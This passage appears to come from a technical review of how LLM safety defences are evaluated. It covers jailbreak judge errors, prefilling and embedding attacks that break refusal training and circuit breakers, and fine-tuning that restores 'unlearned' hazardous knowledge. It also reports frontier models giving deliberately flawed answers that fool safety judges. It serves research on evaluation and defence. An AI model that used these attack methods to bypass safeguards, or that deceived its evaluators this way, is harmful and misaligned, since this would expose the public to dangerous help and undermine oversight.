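*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026; first released in 2025) found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. This tendency varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause. More capable models were better at producing such answers.

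These answers fooled every output-based judge tested. This makes the measured ASR too high, and an attack that stops at the first flagged response ends its search before getting any real help. The evaluator can't tell whether more search would have produced a correct answer.

Panfilov and colleagues detected the deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They validated the probes on questions with verifiable answers. Using probes requires access to those activations, so an outside tester of a closed model can't use them without the developer's help.

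Developers may also deliberately train models to give answers that look harmful to automated judges but are unusable. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) describes training that makes models tend to respond this way when a jailbreak gets through. For a model trained this way, a high ASR from an automated judge would be poor evidence that an attacker can get real help.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

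Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 10% of a set of harmless but ambiguous responses. If their errors are independent, all three will flag about 0.1% of the responses, but if they react to the same misleading feature, they could all flag the same 10%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that judges share errors. For several requests, its four judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong according to the human labels. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

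Each judge was also scored on the responses that the other three had all gotten wrong. Three of the judges were right on 17% to 30% of these responses, compared with 51% to 59% of responses overall. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

Disagreement between judges can still help to choose which responses people should read, because it marks a response as ambiguous, but it isn't safe to skip the responses on which judges agree. The researchers also compiled a set of 41 requests on which the judges did best, raising average accuracy to 70%. Using this set makes comparisons between attacks somewhat more reliable, but it may leave out the subtle kinds of harm that are hardest to judge.

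### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is for people to read a sample of responses from the attack and model being tested. A judge's error rate on another model can be badly misleading. Hughes and colleagues reported that the HarmBench classifier had a false-positive rate of 43% on the model with circuit breakers, but 3% on Claude 3 Opus and 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator who had checked the judge only on the Claude models would have overestimated how often the attack broke the circuit breakers.

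The sample should include responses that the judge did not flag. Harmful responses may be rare among these. If 0.5% are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 61% of the time. Sampling mostly from unflagged responses that aren't plain refusals would probably find more misses for the same amount of reading.

Human labels also contain errors. Gao had two people independently label 80 of the responses whose verdicts the added text had reversed. They disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the refusal sentence had misled one of them. All 80 contained the harmful content. Some answers also take expert knowledge to assess, which is a problem when labelers must decide whether instructions would work.

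Another remedy is to keep sampling after the first flagged response. With the 22% precision from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one flagged response gives a 22% chance that the attack really worked on the request. The study found that a single flagged response from Best-of-N was especially weak evidence. If the judge's errors are independent, five flagged responses raise the chance to about 70%, and ten raise it to about 91%. But if a request always leads to the same kind of harmless answer, the judge may make the same mistake ten times, so people should still read a few of the flagged responses.

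Ten flagged responses out of 20 attempts are much better evidence of a successful jailbreak than ten out of 10,000, because a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten harmless responses in 10,000.

Using a separate judge to score the final results guards against attacks that exploit the judge guiding their search, although Geisler and colleagues' attack kept much of its advantage when a separate judge scored it. Sharing a judge does not always lead to a high score. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, PAIR used the same Qwen3 model during its search as for the final rubric scores, but scored only 20.7%. A separate judge removes only part of the problem because judges share errors.

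### Tasks with checkable answers

An evaluator can avoid using a judge by testing whether a jailbreak gets the model to solve a problem with a known answer. The harmless-word test from the Purple Problem also needs no judge, but it measures only whether the model breaks a rule, not the quality of its answers.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained or instructed models to refuse math or biology questions, attacked the models, and checked their answers. In a third version, they reworded math problems to involve dangerous objects, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They kept a reworded problem only if the model could solve a similar version about harmless fantasy objects, so the rewording itself was unlikely to cause wrong answers.

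They call the share of accuracy lost to a jailbreak the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the original model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, and A_jail is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

All eight attacks got past the models' refusals on math, but they reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced it only a little. PAIR and similar rewriting attacks reduced it by up to 92%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have rated both kinds of attack about equally. The small drop under the best attacks also shows that training the models to refuse had not destroyed their ability.

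In 2024, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so refusal could not explain any difference in the answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Much of the difference came from the 19 jailbreaks that encode the request in a cipher, because the stronger models were better at decoding the requests.

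The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by about 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

Anthropic ran the study and tested only its own models. Most of the jailbreaks do not get past the company's current classifiers. Still, the trend makes it harder for developers to argue that a jailbroken model is too impaired to be dangerous.

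More capable models should give fewer useless answers out of confusion, which reduces one common source of false positives. But if these models also become better at giving deliberately wrong answers, the remaining false positives will be harder to detect.

Checkable tasks substitute harmless questions for harmful ones, and a model may treat the two differently, which better grading can't fix. Claude might answer a jailbroken biology question correctly but give a subtly wrong answer to a request for help with a weapon. An evaluator can use these tasks to measure how much an attack damages a model's abilities, but still needs people with the right expertise to check a sample of the harmful answers.

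## Refusal training and circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Refusal training and circuit breakers both looked much more robust in their first tests than in later ones. Prefilling is an easy first check on either defense because it needs no search or gradients.

Prefilling also helps interpret a failed GCG attack, because prefilling the compliant opening is equivalent to reaching a target loss of zero. If a model refuses under GCG but complies after a prefill, the search failed to produce the opening, and a better search might succeed. If the model doesn't comply after the prefill either, lowering the target loss further is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should change the objective.

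Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker results show both patterns. On the ordinary refusal-trained Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 44.5% of requests and prefilling on 84.9%, so much of GCG's shortfall came from its search. On the model with circuit breakers, the rates were 2.5% and 3.3%. The usual compliant opening was a poor target for that model, and a better search for it would have raised GCG's success rate little.

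### Why a few prefilled words are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, the versions from before any safety training. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At each position k in an answer y, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

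$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every possible next token. For Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

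Training can stop there because of how the probability of an answer breaks down. If h is a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Such a model would never give the harmful answer on its own, but would always finish it if an attacker supplied the first token.

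Qi and colleagues argue that standard training does little to lower the chance that a model continues a harmful answer once it has begun one. People who write example answers for training don't normally start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once its answers to harmful requests nearly always begin with a refusal, the model is hardly ever penalized for continuing a harmful one.

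Starting the response with a refusal phrase made even a model without safety training look fairly safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers prefilled one of five refusal phrases.

Without an attack, the Llama 2 chat model gave no harmful answers to these instructions. The table shows how often it answered harmfully when prefilled with text from a harmful answer, before and after the additional training that Qi and colleagues proposed.

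| Prefilled tokens | Original chat model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

A five-token prefill produces most of the effect on the original model, and going from 20 to 40 tokens adds less than a percentage point. Later tests found that a prefill's content also matters a great deal, so an evaluator who varied only the length would conclude too early that prefilling had converged at about 57%.

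### Deeper refusal training and how it was tested

The proposed fix trains the model to recover after a bad start. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. In half the cases k is zero, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues used 256 such examples and mixed in harmless instructions x′ with the model's original responses y′, so that it would keep its abilities:

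$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

They set α, the weight on the safety examples, to 0.2.

The training also helped against attacks that did not use prefilling. On AdvBench, GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. On another set of requests, the success rate of an attack that only varies the sampling settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0%. The GCG result is limited evidence of robustness, because standard GCG optimizes for a compliant opening, and the model had learned to recover from such openings. An attack with a different objective could succeed more often.

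The prefills in the original test were also shorter than the longest ones used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens and used the beginnings as prefills. With 500-token prefills, a Gemma 2 model with the deeper training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary Gemma 2 model refused about 1% or less.

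The deeper training still helped far beyond the depth that Qi and colleagues had trained for, but it failed on roughly half the requests. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues consider a strong example of deep alignment, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These refusal rates come from a keyword search of the next 50 tokens. A model that continued with harmless text without refusing would count as a failure, so the share of harmful continuations could be somewhat lower than the share counted as failures.

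Attackers can also get around the training without longer prefills. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that controls each step of the answer and can pick a less likely token instead of the start of a refusal. It extracted harmful content from models with the deeper training, because that training had made harmful continuations improbable but left them among the 20 most likely tokens. The paper proposes training on the ranking of tokens instead of only their probabilities.

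*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to training, which concentrates the learning signal on early tokens and leaves later positions undertrained. Its remedy targets those later positions and greatly reduced attack success in the paper's own tests.

Zhang and colleagues' safeguard does not change the model's weights. At regular intervals, it inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, which often makes the model refuse partway through a harmful answer. A second version trains a linear probe on the model's activations at those tokens and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. With the probe, the refusal rate stayed near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, and the success rate of standard prompt attacks such as GCG and PAIR fell from over 50% to below 3%.

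Those results are weak evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who knows about it and optimizes against it. Zou and colleagues gave the same warning about probes they had tested as an alternative to circuit breakers. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out a check that is not part of the weights.

Another approach, deliberative alignment, trains a model on a stronger model's safety reasoning so that it thinks about a request before answering. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) accept that this goes deeper than refusal training, but attribute remaining unsafe behavior to the base model.

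### Prefilling in 2026

Prefilling still works on most open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from six developers with 23 kinds of prefill. They tried five versions of each kind on 179 clearly harmful requests, making 115 attempts per request. They counted an attempt as a success only if two judge models both rated the response harmful.

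They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. In these trials, DeepSeek-R1 complied at least once with 83% of requests, so prefilling can account for only a small part of its final success rate on that model. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused much more consistently. When an attacker could use all 23 kinds of prefill, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for the most resistant one, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

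The choice of prefill made a large difference. Averaged over six recent models, a generic phrase of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests, a phrase that also named the request worked on 47.1%, and the best kind of prefill worked on 73.7%. This casts some doubt on the 3.3% success rate that Zou and colleagues measured for prefill attacks on circuit breakers, because their prefills were compliant phrases that restated the request, and they note that more specific text can work better.

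Two models looked robust until Struppek and colleagues adapted the prefill to each one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b complied with 25% of requests when they put the prefill in its reasoning, and with at least 99% when they placed it elsewhere. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general-purpose kind of prefill succeeded on about 32% of requests. A prefill written for that model raised the rate to 54.8%, and a further change raised it to 83.8%.

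Some of these successes may be less useful to an attacker than they appear. The prefill placement that worked so well on gpt-oss also bypassed the model's reasoning, which reduced its accuracy on a math test by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of prefill. For several other models, most of the harmful text appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer often contained a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because users can read the reasoning.

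Access to prefilling has narrowed for closed models. Anthropic used to recommend it to developers for controlling the format of an answer. As of Claude 4.6, its interface rejects any request with a prefilled answer, according to Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro. Developers can also no longer force Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 to use a tool, according to the September 1, 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Zou and colleagues had compared forced tool use to prefilling because both fix how the response begins, but the release notes do not give a reason for the change.

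Removing the feature prevents an easy attack by users, but it also means outside evaluators can no longer directly test whether a model's refusals go deeper than the first few tokens. The developer can still run that test internally.

### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers are meant to fix shallow refusals by changing the model's internal representations. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals.

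For a harmful text x_s, the training compares the vectors that the two copies compute at layers 10 and 20. It penalizes the new copy if its vectors point in a similar direction to the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the penalty disappears once the vectors are at right angles. For a harmless text x_r, the training penalizes any change:

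$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\| r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{new}}(x_r) \big\|_2$$

At the start, only the first loss counted. Its weight then fell while the second loss's weight rose, until the two weights were equal. The procedure took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

For Llama 3, the researchers often had to leave out the harmful request and show the model only the harmful answer. With the request present, the model's existing refusal training could keep the harmful representations from appearing, which would have left nothing to reroute.

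Zou and colleagues described circuit breakers as independent of the attack, because any successful attack must make the model compute the representations behind a harmful answer. Across nine attacks and a test with plain requests, they reduced the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

Circuit-breaker training changes the model's representations of the harmful texts in its data set, in the hope that the change will extend to other harmful texts. But the model may still have another internal route to an equally harmful answer, and an attacker can search for inputs that lead to one. Zou and colleagues also chose the training settings using attack prompts prepared in advance, so their tuning did not include an attacker who responded to the new safeguard.

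### The embedding attack as an unbounded check

An embedding attack is the most direct way to search for such inputs. It adds S extra vectors, the rows of a matrix A, to the vectors E(x) of the request and adjusts them by gradient descent to make a compliant opening t more likely:

$$\min_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{S \times d}} \; -\log p\big(t \mid E(x), A\big)$$

Here d is the length of each vector. The attack uses the same loss as GCG, but the attacker can make small changes in any direction instead of swapping one token for another. In Llama 3 8B each vector has 4,096 entries, so 20 vectors give the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust.

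Nothing limits the size of A, so this attack can serve as the unbounded check described earlier. If it fails, there is reason to suspect a problem with the attack.

Some of the results that Zou and colleagues published already gave reason to doubt their embedding attack. Against Llama 3 without circuit breakers, an ordinary refusal-trained model, it succeeded on 80.4% of requests, and simple prefilling did better. Against Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR beat the embedding attack, and so did even a set of reused TAP prompts, which succeeded on 17.5% of requests. Any of these comparisons would have justified checking the optimizer before crediting the safeguard for the low success rates.

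### Why the original attack failed

Schwinn and Geisler made their changes in the original code and kept the same evaluation script, which used the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request scored during the attack | 100% | 100% |

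The first change added about 42 percentage points on both models. The safeguard and the judge stayed the same, so the original search must have been ending at poor solutions when much better ones were available. Pintor and colleagues' unconstrained-failure indicator is meant to detect this kind of fault. The combined figure doesn't separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the starting point.

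Scoring 20 answers during the attack fixed a version of silent success, where an attack succeeds partway through but its final result fails. It also gave the attack more attempts. Schwinn and Geisler note that they could have restarted the search from several random points instead, but scoring the intermediate answers took less compute.

The jump to 100% also shows that none of the requests that had resisted was out of reach of this attack. If circuit breakers had made half of the requests unbreakable, 20 answers per request would have left the success rate near 50%. If instead the attack had about a 52% chance of success on each answer for every request, 20 independent failures in a row would have a probability of less than one in a million. The real mix of requests was probably somewhere between these two cases.

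With 20 answers per request, a judge's false positives could inflate the result. Schwinn and Geisler therefore read 20 random answers for both models and found one false positive, but the judge had correctly marked several other answers to the same request as successes. They also read 20 answers that the judge had marked as failures and found that three were successes. They concluded that the judge probably hadn't overestimated the success rate.

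One error in a sample of 20 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true error rate of up to about 22%, and Hughes and colleagues found far more false positives when they used the same classifier on the model with circuit breakers. The true attack success rate could therefore be somewhat below 100%, but classifier errors seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between 9.6% and 100%.

### When more steps make the attack worse

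Running the original attack for longer might not have helped. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) measured success at three points during an embedding attack on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The input consisted entirely of optimized vectors, with no written request. The table shows the success rate of the current input at each step, with one greedy answer per input.

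| Input length | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 vectors | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 100 vectors | 72% | 38% | 18% |

With 100 vectors, the attack was much less successful after 1,000 steps than after 100. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. They explain that the vectors become so specialized in producing the target opening that the model repeats itself afterward. Inputs far from ordinary token vectors can also lead to random text. If the loss kept falling, someone tracking only the loss would think the attack was still improving.

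This is why scoring answers during the attack can matter so much. Testing only the last input would give 18%, while also testing the input from step 100 would give at least 72%, because a request counts as broken if either input works.

The study's remedy is to keep every entry of the vectors within a chosen number of standard deviations of the average for the model's vocabulary. With 40 input vectors, half of them starting as real tokens, this raised the success rate after 1,000 steps from 62% to 83%. But the limit needs tuning. The same setting reduced the success rate with a single vector from 88% to 8%, presumably because it left too little room to search.

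These rates count only answers that began with the target opening, contained no refusal phrase, and did not repeat more than half of their later tokens. This simple rule catches repetition but doesn't test whether an answer is correct or useful, so the comparison between step counts is more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Attacks that use ordinary tokens

Soon after the circuit-breaker models were released in 2024, other researchers showed that a written prompt could also break the Llama 3 version. They first changed the opening that a suffix search tries to make the model produce. The usual compliant phrases failed, but the fourth opening they tried, which read like the first step of an answer, worked. This fits the prefilling results, which had suggested that the standard opening was the wrong target.

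They did this for only one request and described the weakness as moderate. Critics objected that choosing the opening on the same request used for the test gives little evidence of how often the attack would work. The result does show that the attack's original target was not the best available, but it provides no success rate to compare with 2.5%.

Their second attack dropped the fixed opening and broke the model easily. It searched for a prompt that would make the model's internal activations resemble those of a version altered to be more harmful. The activations only guided the search, so the final attack was an ordinary prompt, and it worked even when the researchers required it to be fluent. Circuit breakers rely on moving harmful representations, so optimizing those representations directly is a natural way to test them.

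Measured success rates on Llama 3 with circuit breakers now cover almost the whole possible range.

| Attack | Access needed | Tested by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Text | Zou and colleagues | 1.2% |
| PAIR | Text | Zou and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Best-of-N, up to 10,000 attempts | Text | Hughes and colleagues | 52% |
| Prefilled compliant phrase | Prefilling | Zou and colleagues | 3.3% |
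| GCG | Gradients | Zou and colleagues | 2.5% |
| GCG, 50 answers | Gradients | Beyer and colleagues | 12% |
| GCG with an objective based on a judge's score | Gradients | Geisler and colleagues | 23% |
| Embedding attack, original | Embeddings | Zou and colleagues | 9.6% |
| Embedding attack, improved | Embeddings | Schwinn and Geisler | 100% |

The tests used different judges and different samples of requests, so small differences between their results mean little. A later attack that used reinforcement learning to find prompts reached a 100% success rate, as described in the section on adaptive attacks.

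### What the broken circuit breakers still offer

The main argument in defense of circuit breakers is that nobody can send raw vectors to a closed chatbot. Zou and colleagues themselves called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong." On this view, the 100% result is weak evidence of the risk from ordinary users, and it is more useful to measure how much harder circuit breakers make a realistic attack.

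There is good evidence that circuit breakers make jailbreaking harder. With the same budget of 10,000 attempts, Best-of-N succeeded on every request against the ordinary Llama 3 model but on only 52% against the version with circuit breakers. Geisler and colleagues' judge-based version of GCG succeeded on 73% of requests without circuit breakers and 23% with them. One critic of the 2024 prompt attacks argued that quadrupling the number of GCG runs needed per success would already be a strong result for a safeguard, even if attackers could still break it.

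Part of that gain may come from refusing more in general. The group that found the prompt attacks also tested the model on harmless requests designed to look suspicious. It refused 4% of them without circuit breakers and 38.5% with them. Zou and colleagues measured a much smaller increase on everyday conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2%. A model that refuses requests because they contain alarming words will stop some attacks, but it will also refuse some legitimate questions.

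Despite the reply, the stronger claim in the original paper does not hold. Zou and colleagues cited the embedding attack's low success rate as evidence about worst-case attackers, and the improved attack showed that this inference was wrong. Embedding attacks are a realistic threat to open-weight models, although most attackers with the weights would probably fine-tune the model instead, because that is easier.

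The released circuit-breaker models can also serve as positive controls for tests of newer safeguards. Two of the embedding-attack configurations compared in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* succeeded on only 2% and 12% of requests against circuit breakers, although Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100%. Before treating a failed embedding attack as evidence of robustness, an evaluator should check that the same attack, with the same settings, can break the original circuit breakers.

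## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training under fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it, and a short fine-tuning run usually undoes its refusal training. Unlearning should be harder to undo, because it aims to remove the hazardous knowledge from the weights. It is hard to test whether unlearning has succeeded, because a model that has lost the knowledge and one that withholds it can give the same answers to every question.

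### Removed or only hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights would look no different, apart from chance, had the other year been the true one. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero:

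$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so evaluators usually test the model on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material without covering it directly. Guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy, and developers usually count unlearning as successful if the model's accuracy falls to about that level while its general knowledge stays intact.

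A score of 25% on four-choice questions shows only that the model does no better than chance in that format. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a model that had been trained to unlearn its knowledge of bioweapons. It scored close to 25% in the standard format, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Its accuracy rose above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's chat template and read its written answers.

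### Getting knowledge back without teaching it

Stronger evidence comes from attacks that recover answers without supplying them. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 short-answer questions they wrote, the ordinary Llama 2 model got 34.5% right and the unlearned model 3.6%. They then optimized an embedding attack toward an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer, and the unlearned model's score rose to 30.9%.

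The attack's vectors probably did not contain the answers. The best result came from a single vector shared by all the questions, and an attack optimized on a quarter of the questions still scored 28.6% on the rest.

But the comparison with the ordinary model is uneven. The attack had 20 tries at each question, and a question counted if the right keyword appeared in any of them. The ordinary model had one try, and would presumably have scored higher with 20. Sampling 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, with no embedding attack, gave about 28%. Repeated sampling alone therefore recovered much of the knowledge, and the results don't show how much the optimization added.

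In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of attacks on three protected versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. One used RMU, which scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text. Another used NPO, which trains the model to make hazardous answers less likely. The third, included for comparison, used DPO, an ordinary form of refusal training. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, where the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

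| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples of other material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the unlearned material | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting the weights most responsible for the protection | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
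| An adapted version of GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The ten examples came from the retain set, the material that unlearning is supposed to leave intact, here general biology. The attack made three passes over them, only 30 training steps, and recovered 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Ten passages on other topics are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

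Removing directions requires no training. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues found the direction between the average activations of the original and unlearned models, then removed the part of the unlearned model's activations along that direction as it ran. One direction per layer can't hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The NPO model resisted the attacks best, but it had also lost some general knowledge. It scored 52.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, compared with 58.1% for the original model. This wider loss may explain some of the accuracy that the attacks failed to recover.

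Earlier tests had found GCG ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues warn that the noise RMU adds to the model's activations can disrupt a standard GCG search, so a failed attack can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Their version of GCG searches for a prefix that makes the activations resemble those of the original model. With these prefixes, the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy rose to 53.9%, but in conversation it often gave wrong and overconfident answers.

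### Fine-tuning as a forecast of other attacks

Extra access can only help an attacker, so the worst case under tampering (any attack that alters the weights or activations) is at least as bad as the worst case under prompt attacks. Fine-tuning is also far easier to get working than a search over tokens. A fine-tuning run that uses little compute may therefore give a rough upper estimate of what a good prompt attack could recover, even if the model's weights stay private.

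The results from Łucki and colleagues fit this. Fine-tuning on five examples beat the adapted GCG on all three models, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and a fine-tuning run with poor settings could easily do worse than a good prompt attack. In a related workshop paper, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* (2024), Che and colleagues found that off-the-shelf attacks worked to varying degrees against eight ways of removing a capability.

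If fine-tuning an unlearned model on unrelated text restores the knowledge but a prompt attack doesn't, the knowledge was still in the model, so the prompt attack's failure isn't evidence that unlearning removed it.

### A control for new learning

Fine-tuning can teach a model something it did not know, which makes its results harder to interpret than those of most prompt attacks. If a model answers questions about hazardous material after an attacker trains it on that material, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh. Evaluators often measure how many training steps relearning takes and treat fast relearning as a sign of hidden knowledge, but they need a baseline to judge what counts as fast.

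Deeb and Roger solved this by using sets of independent facts, in which knowing some facts does not help anyone guess the others. They unlearned all the facts, split each set at random into T and V, fine-tuned the model on T, and tested it on V. Training on T may undo whatever mechanism was hiding both halves, but it gives the model no information about the answers in V.

The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The attacker trained on 628 facts and the test used 157. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested the model after each of six passes through the data, and used the best result. They measured

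$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For three unlearning methods, including RMU, the recovery rate was at least 88% on everything the model had learned in pretraining. Unlearning more aggressively did not help much. In one test on the event years, RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep to 25%, and training on T still brought back most of the unlearned years.

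The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it counts correct guesses as knowledge. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 35 points for the original and 27.8 for the unlearned model, which lowers the rate to 79%, but the knowledge is still far from removed.

To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger paired invented names with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen these pairs and trained it on some of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, which is close to guessing, especially since it was the best result from many settings. They ran this control only on the invented birthdays, so the independence of the pretraining facts depends on how they chose and filtered the questions.

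The birthdays also show that unlearning can do well on this test. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays, then applied three unlearning methods, and found recovery rates below 35% for two of them. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so those two methods may have removed almost everything. Knowledge from a recent fine-tuning run may be shallower and easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. If so, tests on invented facts, which are common in unlearning research, could make a method look more robust than it would be on real hazards.

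As a positive control, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The attack can still miss knowledge that is hidden differently. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, recovering the facts in T might not recover those in V. A low recovery rate, like any other failed attack, therefore gives only a lower bound on how much knowledge remains in the weights.

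What a recovered answer shows depends on the training data:

| Attacker trains on | If accuracy returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tested facts themselves | The model may have relearned them | Needs a comparison with a model that never knew them |
| Other unlearned facts | The tested facts were probably hidden | The facts must be independent, which is hard to arrange for skills such as coding |
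| Unrelated text | The tested facts were almost certainly hidden | May be too weak to undo the hiding |

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer can try to make the hiding harder to undo. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that attacks the model during training. It starts from a model with an ordinary unlearning safeguard and repeats the following steps 750 times:

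1. Fine-tune the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are. TAR wants them to stay uncertain.
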